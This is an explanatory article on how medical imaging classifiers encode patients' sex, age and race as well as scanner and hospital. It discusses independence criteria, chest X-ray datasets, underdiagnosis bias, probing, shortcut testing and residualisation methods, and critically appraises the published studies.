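# Invariance of medical imaging models to sex, age, race, scanner and hospital, and how it is measured

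## What is an invariant representation, and why would a hospital want one?

In medical imaging, an invariant representation is a numerical summary of an image that carries no information about a chosen attribute, such as the patient's sex or the scanner used. Interest in such summaries grew because neural networks trained to find disease also pick up these attributes, and some of these networks make more mistakes on some groups of patients than on others. "No information" can mean two things here, and a network that satisfies one often violates the other.

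A disease classifier takes an image X and returns a probability for a diagnosis Y, such as fluid around the lung, which radiologists call a pleural effusion. Most classifiers of this kind have two parts. The encoder is a long stack of layers, each transforming the output of the layer before, and it ends in a list of numbers, often a thousand or so. That list is the representation, and the numbers in it are the features, F. The head is usually a single layer that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

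F = encoder(X)

p(Y = 1) = σ(w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + b)

Here σ is the converting function, and the weights w, the constant b and the encoder's parameters are all learned in training. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, stress that the head determines which information affects the output. A feature can reveal the patient's race without affecting the prediction if its weight is zero.

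Standard training (empirical risk minimisation) adjusts both parts together to reduce the average prediction error on a set of labelled images. The objective doesn't refer to medicine, so training can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error, whether that is a pool of fluid at the base of the lung or a feature of the patient or machine that happens to correlate with effusions in those images. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) splits an image into the structures that the disease causes and the features that the attribute causes. An invariant representation is an attempt to keep the former and drop the latter.

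### Attributes, shortcuts and confounders

A denotes the attribute, which may be a protected attribute or an acquisition variable. A protected attribute is a patient characteristic, such as sex, age or race, on which unequal treatment raises a legal or ethical concern. An acquisition variable records how the image was made (the scanner, the protocol, the stain on a tissue slide, the hospital). The mathematics is the same for both, so a test of whether F varies with sex can also test whether it varies with scanner.

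Patient characteristics such as sex and age can be related to disease. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) gives these examples: breast cancer is more common in women, pattern baldness in men, and melanoma in people with lighter skin. A model may therefore perform worse without this information. A scanner, however, cannot cause a condition such as an effusion. If one scanner's images show more disease than another's, the reason must be which patients went to each scanner or how people labelled the images.

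In *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) list a third of the images in a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital as portable, and note that some patients are not healthy enough to stand for the usual view. Portable machines are largely for patients who cannot easily get to the X-ray room, so how ill a patient is affects both the type of machine used and the chance of an effusion. Severity of illness is then a confounder, a common cause that produces an association between two things (here machine and diagnosis) when neither affects the other. The way patients enter a dataset can also create confounding, for instance if a hospital admits only people with diseases that its doctors study.

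Protected attributes also have confounders. In the two chest X-ray collections that Glocker and colleagues analysed, Black patients were on average two to eight years younger than White and Asian patients and had fewer effusions. The age difference may explain some of the difference in effusions.

A network can learn an association of this sort as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the data change. If portable images mostly come from very sick people, a network can learn to treat the look of a portable image as a sign of effusion. At a hospital that uses portable machines for nearly everyone, that cue is useless. Shortcuts based on protected attributes can also harm atypical patients at the same hospital, and Brown and colleagues give the examples of men with breast cancer and dark-skinned people with melanoma. Because age or sex may be a legitimate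 clue as well as a misleading one, they count the effect of such an attribute as a shortcut only when it does not considerably improve performance but does affect fairness. Applying this definition requires a judgment about how much improvement is considerable.

### Two kinds of independence

The stricter-sounding demand is marginal independence, F ⊥ A. It requires

P(F | A = a) = P(F) for every value a.

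Someone who saw only a patient's features could then guess the attribute no better than from its overall frequency. Conditional independence, F ⊥ A | Y, requires

P(F | Y = y, A = a) = P(F | Y = y) for every a and y.

Here the features may contain information about the attribute, but they provide no further information about it once the diagnosis is known.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have a chest X-ray, and 10% of the women and 30% of the men have an effusion. A perfect classifier flags exactly the patients with an effusion.

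| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an effusion | 100 | 300 |
| Patients without | 900 | 700 |
| Share flagged, all patients | 10% | 30% |
| Share flagged, patients with an effusion | 100% | 100% |
| Share flagged, patients without | 0% | 0% |

The output depends on sex overall, since the classifier flags men three times as often as women. Guessing "man" for each of the 400 flagged patients and "woman" for the other 1,600 would be right 1,200 times out of 2,000, or 60%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the output does not depend on sex. The classifier therefore violates marginal independence but satisfies conditional independence. It currently makes no mistakes, and to equalise the overall rates it would have to start making some, for example by missing 200 of the sick men or flagging 200 healthy women. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant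 models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, make the same point with breast cancer, where a classifier that returned equally many positives for men and women would be a bad one.

The example concerns the model's output, but both conditions apply to its features, which is a stronger requirement. If the perfect classifier has a single feature, equal to 1 for an effusion and 0 otherwise, then F is just Y and conditional independence holds. If we add a feature that measures breast tissue and give it zero weight in the head, the predictions stay the same, but F now depends on sex among patients with the same diagnosis, so conditional independence fails.

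As Petersen and colleagues note, any independence that holds for the features F also holds for the predictions, because the predictions are a fixed function of F. If F ⊥ A | Y holds and the hospital uses one decision threshold for everyone, the classifier misses the same share of sick women as of sick men and raises false alarms at the same rate in both groups. This is a large part of the appeal of the conditional version, although which condition fits a given problem depends on what causes the groups to differ.

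Such differences in disease rates are common. In a collection from Stanford, Glocker and colleagues found an effusion label on 41% of images from White patients, 42% from Asian patients and 33% from Black patients. In the Boston collection, the figures were 27%, 27% and 16%.

### CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

Much of the research on this subject uses those two collections. CheXpert, the Stanford collection, holds 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken between October 2002 and July 2017 in inpatient and outpatient centres (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, *CheXpert*, 2019). MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, and includes all the chest X-rays they had in that period.

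The labels for the several hundred thousand images come from reports that radiologists wrote during routine care, not from a separate review of the images. Irvin and colleagues built a rule-based program that reads the "Impression" section of each report, where the radiologist sums up the main findings. The program searches for phrases that refer to any of 14 observations: 12 abnormalities, support devices such as tubes, and "No Finding". It then uses the surrounding wording to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, so "cannot exclude pneumothorax" is classified as uncertain. Finally, it combines the mentions of each observation into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if there is an uncertain mention but no positive one, and blank if the observation is never mentioned. "No Finding" applies when no abnormality is positive or uncertain.

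Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran the same program on the MIMIC-CXR reports alongside an older one, NegBio, and marked the cases where the two disagreed (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). They used the impression section of each report, which about 83% of the reports had, and otherwise used the findings section or the last part of the text.

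These labels are more reliable for some findings than for others. A radiologist labelled 687 of the Boston reports by hand as a check. The program's F1 score, which combines how many mentions it catches with how many of its catches are right, was 0.973 for pleural effusion and 0.531 for "No Finding". The sample deliberately over-represented disease and contained only 30 true cases of "No Finding", so that score is lower than it would be on ordinary reports, but the label is still weak. Even a perfect program would recover only what the radiologist wrote, which is not always what the patient had.

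### Unequal error rates

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known early result on bias in chest X-ray models in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on a third collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three together. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with at least one disease label whom the model labelled "No Finding". In MIMIC-CXR this rate was higher for women, for patients under 20, for Black and Hispanic patients, and for patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The opposite error, labelling a healthy patient as diseased, was less common in these groups, so the models were biased towards "No Finding" for them and not just less accurate.

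In the NIH data the pattern reversed, with men and patients over 80 worst off, though the over-80 figure rests on very few patients and the NIH hospital selects whom it admits. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the labels may contain the biases of the doctors who wrote the reports, and that nobody had checked whether the labelling programs work equally well for every group. Glocker and colleagues later resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in age and disease rates. This reduced but did not eliminate the gaps in true and false positive rates, so some of what looks like a fault in the model comes from who is in the test set.

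A more recent survey, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, August 2026), systematically reviews 27 studies relevant to the United States. Several report lower sensitivity or more underdiagnosis for minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic ones, though the size and direction of the gaps vary by model and type of image. The studies differed too much, and reported too few numbers for each group, for the reviewers to compute an average gap. The collection is also looser than the title suggests, and includes a study of waiting times in children's emergency care, a model for detecting sepsis and several general reviews, none of which measures how accurately a model reads images from patients of different races. The review is decent evidence that researchers keep finding such gaps, but it provides little evidence of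 how big they are.

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) cites a study that compared true-positive rates, the share of sick patients a model detects, across groups in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The gap between the sexes was 6 percentage points on CheXpert and 7 on MIMIC-CXR. By race it was 23 and 28 points, and by age 27 and 25. Newer kinds of model also show gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of around 20 points in underdiagnosis on MIMIC-CXR between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, for a large model trained on images and text together.

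*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease classifiers for several types of image encode age, race and sex in their features. Invariance looks like a natural remedy, because if the features held no trace of an attribute, the classifier's head could not use it to treat patients unequally. American hospitals also have a legal reason to care. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids the health programmes it covers to discriminate through such tools by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The programmes must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors" that measure these attributes and, in the words of the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, to "mitigate the risk of discrimination" that may result. It is not obvious how the duty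 to identify tools applies to a network whose only input is pixels, but the general prohibition does not depend on a tool's inputs.

The motive for invariance to scanner and hospital is mostly practical. Irvin and colleagues' program found an effusion in 40% of the Stanford examinations and 23% of those in Boston. A network trained on both collections can therefore lower its average error by recognising which hospital an image came from, without detecting any fluid. At a third hospital, or after Stanford replaces its machines, that advantage is gone, and the network's predictions may reflect the wrong rate of effusions.

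## How do images and models reveal sex, age, race, scanner and hospital?

A disease classifier can rely on a patient's sex, or on the hospital an image came from, only if its features carry that information. Researchers check for it with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the features of a finished model. To probe an effusion classifier for sex, they would

1. freeze the encoder, so that its parameters no longer change;
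2. run every image X through it and store the features F;
3. discard the disease head and train a new one on F to predict the attribute, p(A = 1) = σ(v₁F₁ + v₂F₂ + … + c), adjusting only the weights v and the constant c;
4. apply the new head to patients whose images played no part in the training, and report the AUROC.

For sex, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score for "woman" than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For race, Glocker and colleagues compute one AUROC for each group against everyone else.

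An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the features encode the attribute, so the two are not marginally independent, but it doesn't mean that the disease head uses the attribute. A score near 0.5 doesn't prove independence, because a single-layer probe detects only what a weighted sum of the features can pick out. *Shortcut or Overlap* (Sharma, 2026) removed all the age information that a linear classifier could use from a model's features, and a small neural network could still predict age from what was left.

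Claims that AI can recognise a patient's race often mix up findings about three kinds of network. Researchers train the first kind to predict race. They train the second to find disease, but its features may also contain information about race as a by-product. The third kind is foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks whose features other developers build on. The AUROCs for predicting race differ a good deal among the three.

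### Networks trained to recognise race

Networks had already predicted sex and age from chest X-rays and retinal photographs. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that they could also predict race, which radiologists generally believed nobody could tell from an image. They trained ordinary image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) using chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University in Atlanta. The AUROC for every group was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two collections. Networks trained to distinguish only Black from White patients reached 0.96 on chest CT, 0.92 on X-rays of the neck and 0.81 on mammograms.

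Much of the paper is a search for the cue that reveals race. If body size were the cue, for example, a classifier given only the body-mass index should have predicted race well, but it didn't.

| What the classifier had to go on | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnosis labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays of patients with "No Finding" | 0.91–0.95 |
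| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas (such as bone) clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

On mammograms, breast density alone gave 0.54, and density with age 0.61.

The signal for race was also hard to remove. When Gichoya and colleagues shrank the chest X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels, the network's AUROC stayed above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it did better than chance. When they filtered out everything except fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network still recognised race well. In most cases, the network did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole image.

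Gichoya and colleagues conclude that proxies such as body size and disease do not explain the result, but their tests support only the narrower conclusion that these variables, as the hospital recorded them, are not enough to explain it. An image records a patient's build in much finer detail than a body-mass index does, and illness in much finer detail than a row of yes-or-no labels. They acknowledge that, in the bone test, they had no way to check whether bone remained visible after the clipping. They also argue that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had their X-rays in the same locations and by the same processes, presumably regardless of race. This is hard to reconcile with the mixture of portable and fixed machines in MIMIC-CXR. Better evidence on this point is that models still recognized race when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site.

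In an earlier study, Jabbour and colleagues obtained an AUROC of only 0.66 for race on X-rays from 1,296 patients. They first trained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only its final layers on the new images, which Gichoya and colleagues suspect lowered the score. This procedure is close to probing, and probes of disease models give lower scores for race than networks trained specifically to predict it.

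### Networks trained to find disease

Glocker and colleagues probed a standard network with 1,024 features that they had trained to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert. To see what the disease training had contributed, they applied the same probe to three other encoders. The first was trained to detect disease, but only on images of White patients. The second was trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, with no medical images. The third had random parameters.

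| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random parameters | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The disease model's 0.78 for race is at most about 0.01 higher than the result from features trained to classify photographs. An X-ray contains so many traces of race that almost any thousand measurements of the image will capture some of them, and the probe learns to combine them from tens of thousands of labelled images. The pattern is similar for sex, with an AUROC above 0.90 for all three trained encoders. A probe result therefore means little without a baseline from an encoder that had no chance to learn the attribute.

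Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUROC was on average about 0.17 higher for race, and 0.07 higher for sex, than that of the disease model's probes. A network trained only for disease keeps some information about race, but it doesn't seem to learn to extract it as well as a network trained with race labels.

Radiomics features, which are numerical descriptions of a tumour computed by fixed, hand-designed formulas, can also reveal race. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* found this with features from breast MRI. For tissue slides, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) cites earlier work in which the features of networks for subtyping breast and lung cancer, and for predicting a gene mutation in brain tumours, contained information about race.

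The amount of race information a probe finds in a model varies with how researchers train and test the model. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) probed a disease model of the same design for race and scored only 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. They kept one frontal image per patient, randomly rotated and flipped the training images, and included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. Their MIMIC-CXR test set also had equal numbers of positive cases of each disease from each racial group, so a probe could gain little by guessing race from diagnosis. Any of these choices could account for the lower scores, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

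### Foundation models

A foundation model might keep more information about the patient than a disease model does, because it has to serve many purposes. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds on CheXpert in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. Their foundation model had been trained to separate normal from abnormal images on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The disease model was the same CheXpert network as in their earlier study.

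The later study used principal component analysis instead of a probe. This method finds the directions in which patients' features vary most, and the first three directions mainly separate healthy from diseased patients. Along each of these three, the study tested whether men and women had the same distribution of values, and did the same for each pair of racial groups, for a total of 12 tests. It resampled the test patients as the earlier study had. Ten of the 12 tests showed a significant difference in the foundation model, compared with four in the conventional one. Classifiers built on the foundation model also performed less evenly across groups. Their score for detecting effusions, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

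A count of significant tests doesn't measure how large the differences are. The two models also differ in training as well as generality. The conventional network was trained on CheXpert itself, but outsiders couldn't adapt the foundation model's encoder to CheXpert because its developers released only its features. The comparison is a fair warning about this foundation model, but it can't establish that foundation models in general encode more.

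*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares how well a foundation model and three radiologists identify sex, age and race from chest X-rays. The model, CheXzero, learned from the images in MIMIC-CXR and their accompanying reports, without diagnosis labels. The researchers probed the frozen model on 480 MIMIC-CXR images, balanced by sex, age and race. The AUROC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. The radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, judged the same images. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race.

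The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, because it had learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task. CheXzero can also be used without a probe, by measuring how well an image matches a phrase such as "The patient's gender is female". This was less accurate than the probe but still better than chance for most groups. The 0.78 for Black patients matches the figure that Glocker and colleagues got from ImageNet features, though on different data, so medical training may have contributed little to it.

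Newer general-purpose (foundation) models reveal even more about sex. Sharma tested six, three on retinal photographs and three on chest X-rays, and all six encoded both sex and age. The AUROC for sex on chest X-rays was 0.99, including for two models trained only on natural images.

### Anatomy and illness

Anatomy partly explains how models can identify sex and age. Breast tissue shows on a chest X-ray, and the heart's structure differs between men and women and changes with age. Race is a social category with no agreed anatomical marker, so it is much less clear which image features the networks use to identify it.

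In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), researchers generated versions of chest X-rays that raised or lowered a classifier's estimate that the patient was Black, and a panel described what had changed. As the estimate rose, the bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower relative to the top of the lungs, and the upper lungs looked smaller. The panel linked the more prominent bones to higher bone mineral density. It also warned that such findings may reflect social conditions, such as unequal screening and diagnosis for chronic lung disease. Bone can't be the only cue to race if Gichoya and colleagues' clipping worked even roughly. The height of the collarbones depends partly on the patient's posture and the angle of the beam, so that change may reflect how the image was taken.

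Models can infer race from age, sex and illness where racial groups differ in them. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They trained networks on nearly 100,000 heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The AUROC for sex was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. Age estimates were off by an average of 7.4 years at Stanford and 9.3 years at Cedars-Sinai. Race was harder to predict, with AUROCs for the different groups of 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

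They then built training sets of equal size in which they varied how strongly race was correlated with sex. At one extreme, half of the White patients and half of the non-White patients were men. At the other, every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman. They did the same with age, split at 65. Depending on the mixture, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and the highest values were about the same as the networks' AUROC for sex or age. (The test patients must have had a similar skew, because a network that had learned only to tell men from women would score 0.5 for race if race and sex were unrelated among them.) The AUROC for sex and age changed little with the racial mixture, staying between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age.

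A patient's illnesses can also indicate race. In the Cedars-Sinai data, chronic kidney disease appeared in the records of 41% of Black cases and 25% of White cases, and high blood pressure in 71% and 60%. A simple model given only a patient's other illnesses could tell White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as a network trained on that hospital's videos.

Duffy and colleagues infer that most of the networks' success with race could come from such confounders. The experiment shows that a confounder can produce a racial signal, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the actual signal arose that way. The natural sex imbalance at Cedars-Sinai was small, with men making up 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients, and matching the groups by sex only lowered the AUROC for White patients from 0.59 to 0.57. The explanation is also harder to apply to chest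 X-rays, where age, sex, diagnoses and body size together predicted race with an AUROC of 0.65, while the images gave more than 0.95.

### View, exposure and processing

Staff usually X-ray a bedridden patient from the front (an anteroposterior or AP view) and a standing patient from the back (posteroanterior or PA). In the data analyzed in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, 76% of White patients' frontal images were AP views, compared with 72% for Asian, 69% for Black and 66% for Hispanic patients. The view therefore contains a little information about race. A classifier given only the view would separate Black from White patients with an AUROC of about 0.54.

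Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, gives the settings a larger role. Sutariya and Petersen summarise that work as showing that technical parameters such as the view are major contributors to race detection. *RadDiff* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a program that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The researchers ran it on images that a classifier was more than 95% sure came from White or from Asian patients, and concluded that race prediction is "largely driven by non-biological confounders". The method does not support so strong a conclusion, because the classifier may not rely on the differences that the program describes.

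Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested the role of acquisition settings more directly by restricting their data to one make and model of machine, one tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. A network given the full images still distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.99, the same as without the restrictions. The machine was mobile, so most of these images were probably bedside views as well. Lotter may well be right that acquisition settings shift a network's estimate of race, but the network evidently doesn't need differences in machine, voltage or exposure to recognise race, because many other cues remain.

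Processing after the exposure could also add cues, because software turns the detector's readings into shades of grey. Sutariya and Petersen evened out the local contrast before training their disease model, and the probe's AUROC for race stayed at 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and their margins, or cropping the image to a box around them, also made little difference on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, blacking out lowered the AUROC for race to 0.57 and cropping lowered it to 0.59, but blacking out also lowered the AUROC for disease from 0.74 to 0.70. Sutariya and Petersen take the lower CheXpert figures for race as a sign that the features encode less about it. However, they trained the probe on MIMIC-CXR, where it worked about as well as before, and used CheXpert only for testing. The features may therefore hold just as much about race, but in a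 form that transfers less well between hospitals.

Burns and colleagues calculated the proportion of pixels at each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays, then trained classifiers on these proportions alone, without the pixels' positions. The best classifier distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the grey levels contain information about race, but noted that the proportions still reflect the patient's build.

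However, the 0.77 comes from pooling MIMIC-CXR with X-rays from three other academic centres. With the same kind of classifier, the AUROC was 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other centres together. Burns and colleagues point out that their scores generally rose with the amount of data, but the difference in racial mix between the sources is another likely reason for the higher pooled score. Black patients account for about 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 40% of the rest, so a classifier that can tell which source an image came from can predict race better than chance. If it identified the source perfectly and used no other information, its AUROC for race would be 0.63. It could plausibly identify the source from grey levels, because the team converted the three centres' files with its own formula, while MIMIC-CXR was already in a converted format.

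Networks can recognise which hospital an image came from. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, reports that models meant to detect COVID-19 had learned which institution an X-ray came from, and that Zech and colleagues found the same with pneumonia. Tissue slides also carry traces of how they were stained and scanned. When the hospitals in a pooled collection serve different populations, a probe for race therefore partly detects the hospital, and separating the two requires running the probe again within each hospital.

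## Does a model use the attributes it encodes?

The disease head and a probe for sex take the same features as input, but each has its own weights, so a pattern that reveals sex can cancel out in the disease head's weighted sum. Suppose an encoder produces only two features, F₁ and F₂. An effusion adds 1 to both, while being a woman adds 1 to F₁ and subtracts 1 from F₂.

| | F₁ | F₂ | Effusion score (F₁ + F₂) | Sex score (F₁ − F₂) |
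|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy woman | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Man with an effusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Woman with an effusion | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The sex score separates women from men perfectly, and the effusion head gives weight to both features, but the effusion score is the same for men and women with the same diagnosis. The predictions are therefore independent of sex given the diagnosis, even though the features are not.

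Glocker and colleagues contrast this situation with two others. In the first, disease and sex show up in separate features, and a probe can't detect sex if the encoder keeps only the disease feature. In the second, one direction separates both sick from healthy and women from men, so any score that detects the disease also carries information about sex. They regard a model as potentially safe when the attribute cancels out, but advise against using one with a single shared direction if the attribute should play no part in the diagnosis. A probe can score highly on both of these models, so a high score doesn't distinguish them.

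When sex and diagnosis are unrelated in the training data, standard training favours cancelling out the effect of sex on the disease score, because variation with sex would only add errors. When they are related, a score that depends partly on sex has a lower average error. Whether a model uses an attribute should therefore depend more on how the attribute relates to diagnosis in the training data than on how easily a probe can read it.

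A model can perform worse for older patients because it relies on age or because the disease is harder to see in them, so a performance gap between subgroups is not enough to conclude that the model uses the attribute.

### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues vary how strongly a network encodes age and check whether its unfairness varies too. They add a second head that predicts age and train both heads together with the shared encoder. At each training step, the age head produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to the encoder that would make age easier to predict, and they multiply this gradient by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, zero gives standard training, and a negative factor weakens the encoding. Developers also use negative factors to build invariant models, a method called gradient reversal.

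They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125. They measured encoding by the average error of a linear age probe. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, and guessing the average age for everyone gave an average error of 13.6 years. To measure unfairness, they estimated how steeply the true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age, and averaged the absolute values of the two slopes.

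If the network uses age as a shortcut, larger probe errors should go with less unfairness, so their rank correlation should be negative. Brown and colleagues tested this on effusions in the NIH chest X-rays. They also dropped selected patients from the training data to make a biased version, in which age and effusion were more strongly associated, and a balanced version, in which they were not.

| Training data | Age difference, patients with and without an effusion | Rank correlation | Average AUROC for effusion |
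|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | 0.901 |
| Balanced | Close to none | 0.116 (not significant) | 0.883 |

The correlation strengthened when they added a reason to use age and disappeared when they removed it, which is good evidence that the test works. But these networks could encode age about equally well and still differ widely in fairness. Among those with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training. So although *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* links encoding to fairness gaps across many models, a single model's probe score is a poor guide to its fairness.

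For race, they trained networks on CheXpert to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in Black and White patients. The correlation was 0.469. It was positive this time because they measured encoding by the probe's AUROC, which rises as a network encodes more information about race. Some networks were fairer than the standard one and just as accurate, so race information seems to have contributed to the unfairness without being needed for the diagnosis.

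For acne, by contrast, changing how strongly the classifier encoded age didn't consistently change its unfairness (the correlation was −0.177, p = 0.07). In a set of skin photographs from US clinics, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The classifier encoded age strongly and missed acne much more often in older people, with a disparity of up to 53% per decade. Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than the age encoding causes most of this gap. They suggest that a condition may look different in different groups, or that the labels or images may be worse for some groups.

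That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the acne correlation of −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. Researchers also choose how many networks to train, and with enough of them even a trivial correlation becomes significant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects shortcuts but doesn't measure their strength. They also warn that the results can be misleading if the factors don't produce a wide range of encoding, or if some patient groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. Because the test involves training many networks, it evaluates a training procedure and dataset more than the particular model a hospital has bought.

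### Linear residualisation

It is cheaper to leave the encoder alone and subtract the attribute from its features. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, fit a linear regression that predicts each feature from the attribute, and keep what is left over:

F̃ⱼ = Fⱼ − (αⱼ + βⱼA)

Here j indexes the features, and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants fitted by the regression. For sex, the subtraction shifts the features of men and women so that both groups have nearly the same average. The researchers then train a new disease head on F̃ and measure how much the AUROC falls. A large drop means that the linearly encoded information about the attribute helped predict the disease.

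They did this on 230,697 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with six foundation models, ten findings and 24 patient attributes. Twenty of the attributes were other illnesses in the patients' hospital records. The table gives averages over models and findings.

| Attribute removed | AUROC of a linear probe | Drop in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
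| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |

Heart failure had the largest effect on the predictions, and age had the third largest, with a drop of 0.012. Sex had almost no effect, although it was the easiest attribute to read from the features.

The drop depended mainly on how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the data. Kim and colleagues measured this association by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of the finding in patients with and without the attribute. The strength of the association explained about half of the variation in the drops, and adding the probe's score raised that by less than one percentage point. The attributes also ranked almost identically across the six models, although the models differed in design and some had never been trained on medical images. These results fit the idea that a disease head uses any information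 that helps it predict its training labels.

However, after the subtraction, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, both higher than the linear probe's scores before the subtraction. Equalising the group averages leaves other differences in place, such as how widely the features spread in each group or how they vary together. A linear disease head can make little use of these differences, but the model may be able to use them if a hospital adds a more flexible head or retrains the encoder.

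Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by erasing five of the attributes with a nonlinear method. Heart failure and age again mattered most. Sex and race mattered least, with effects about a fifth the size of heart failure's. This supports the ranking but doesn't rule out that the models use sex or race to some extent.

Retraining the head can also hide what the original head relied on. If the original head used a feature that reveals sex, and other features contain much the same disease information, the new head can switch to those and the AUROC will barely fall. A small drop therefore means that the model could do without the attribute's linear trace, but the original head may still have used it.

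### When removal also removes disease

A large drop is ambiguous too. Heart failure causes fluid to build up in and around the lungs, so subtracting information about it from the features probably also removes some of the evidence for an effusion. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so removing age from a retinal model may also remove some of the signs of glaucoma.

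Sharma tries to separate these explanations by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Within the pairs, age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. If erasing them still lowers accuracy, the disease must share a direction in the features with age or sex, and if accuracy no longer drops, the classifier was using their association with the diagnosis. Erasing any directions can lower accuracy somewhat, so he subtracts the drop from erasing directions computed from randomly shuffled ages and sexes, and he averages over 20 different pairings.

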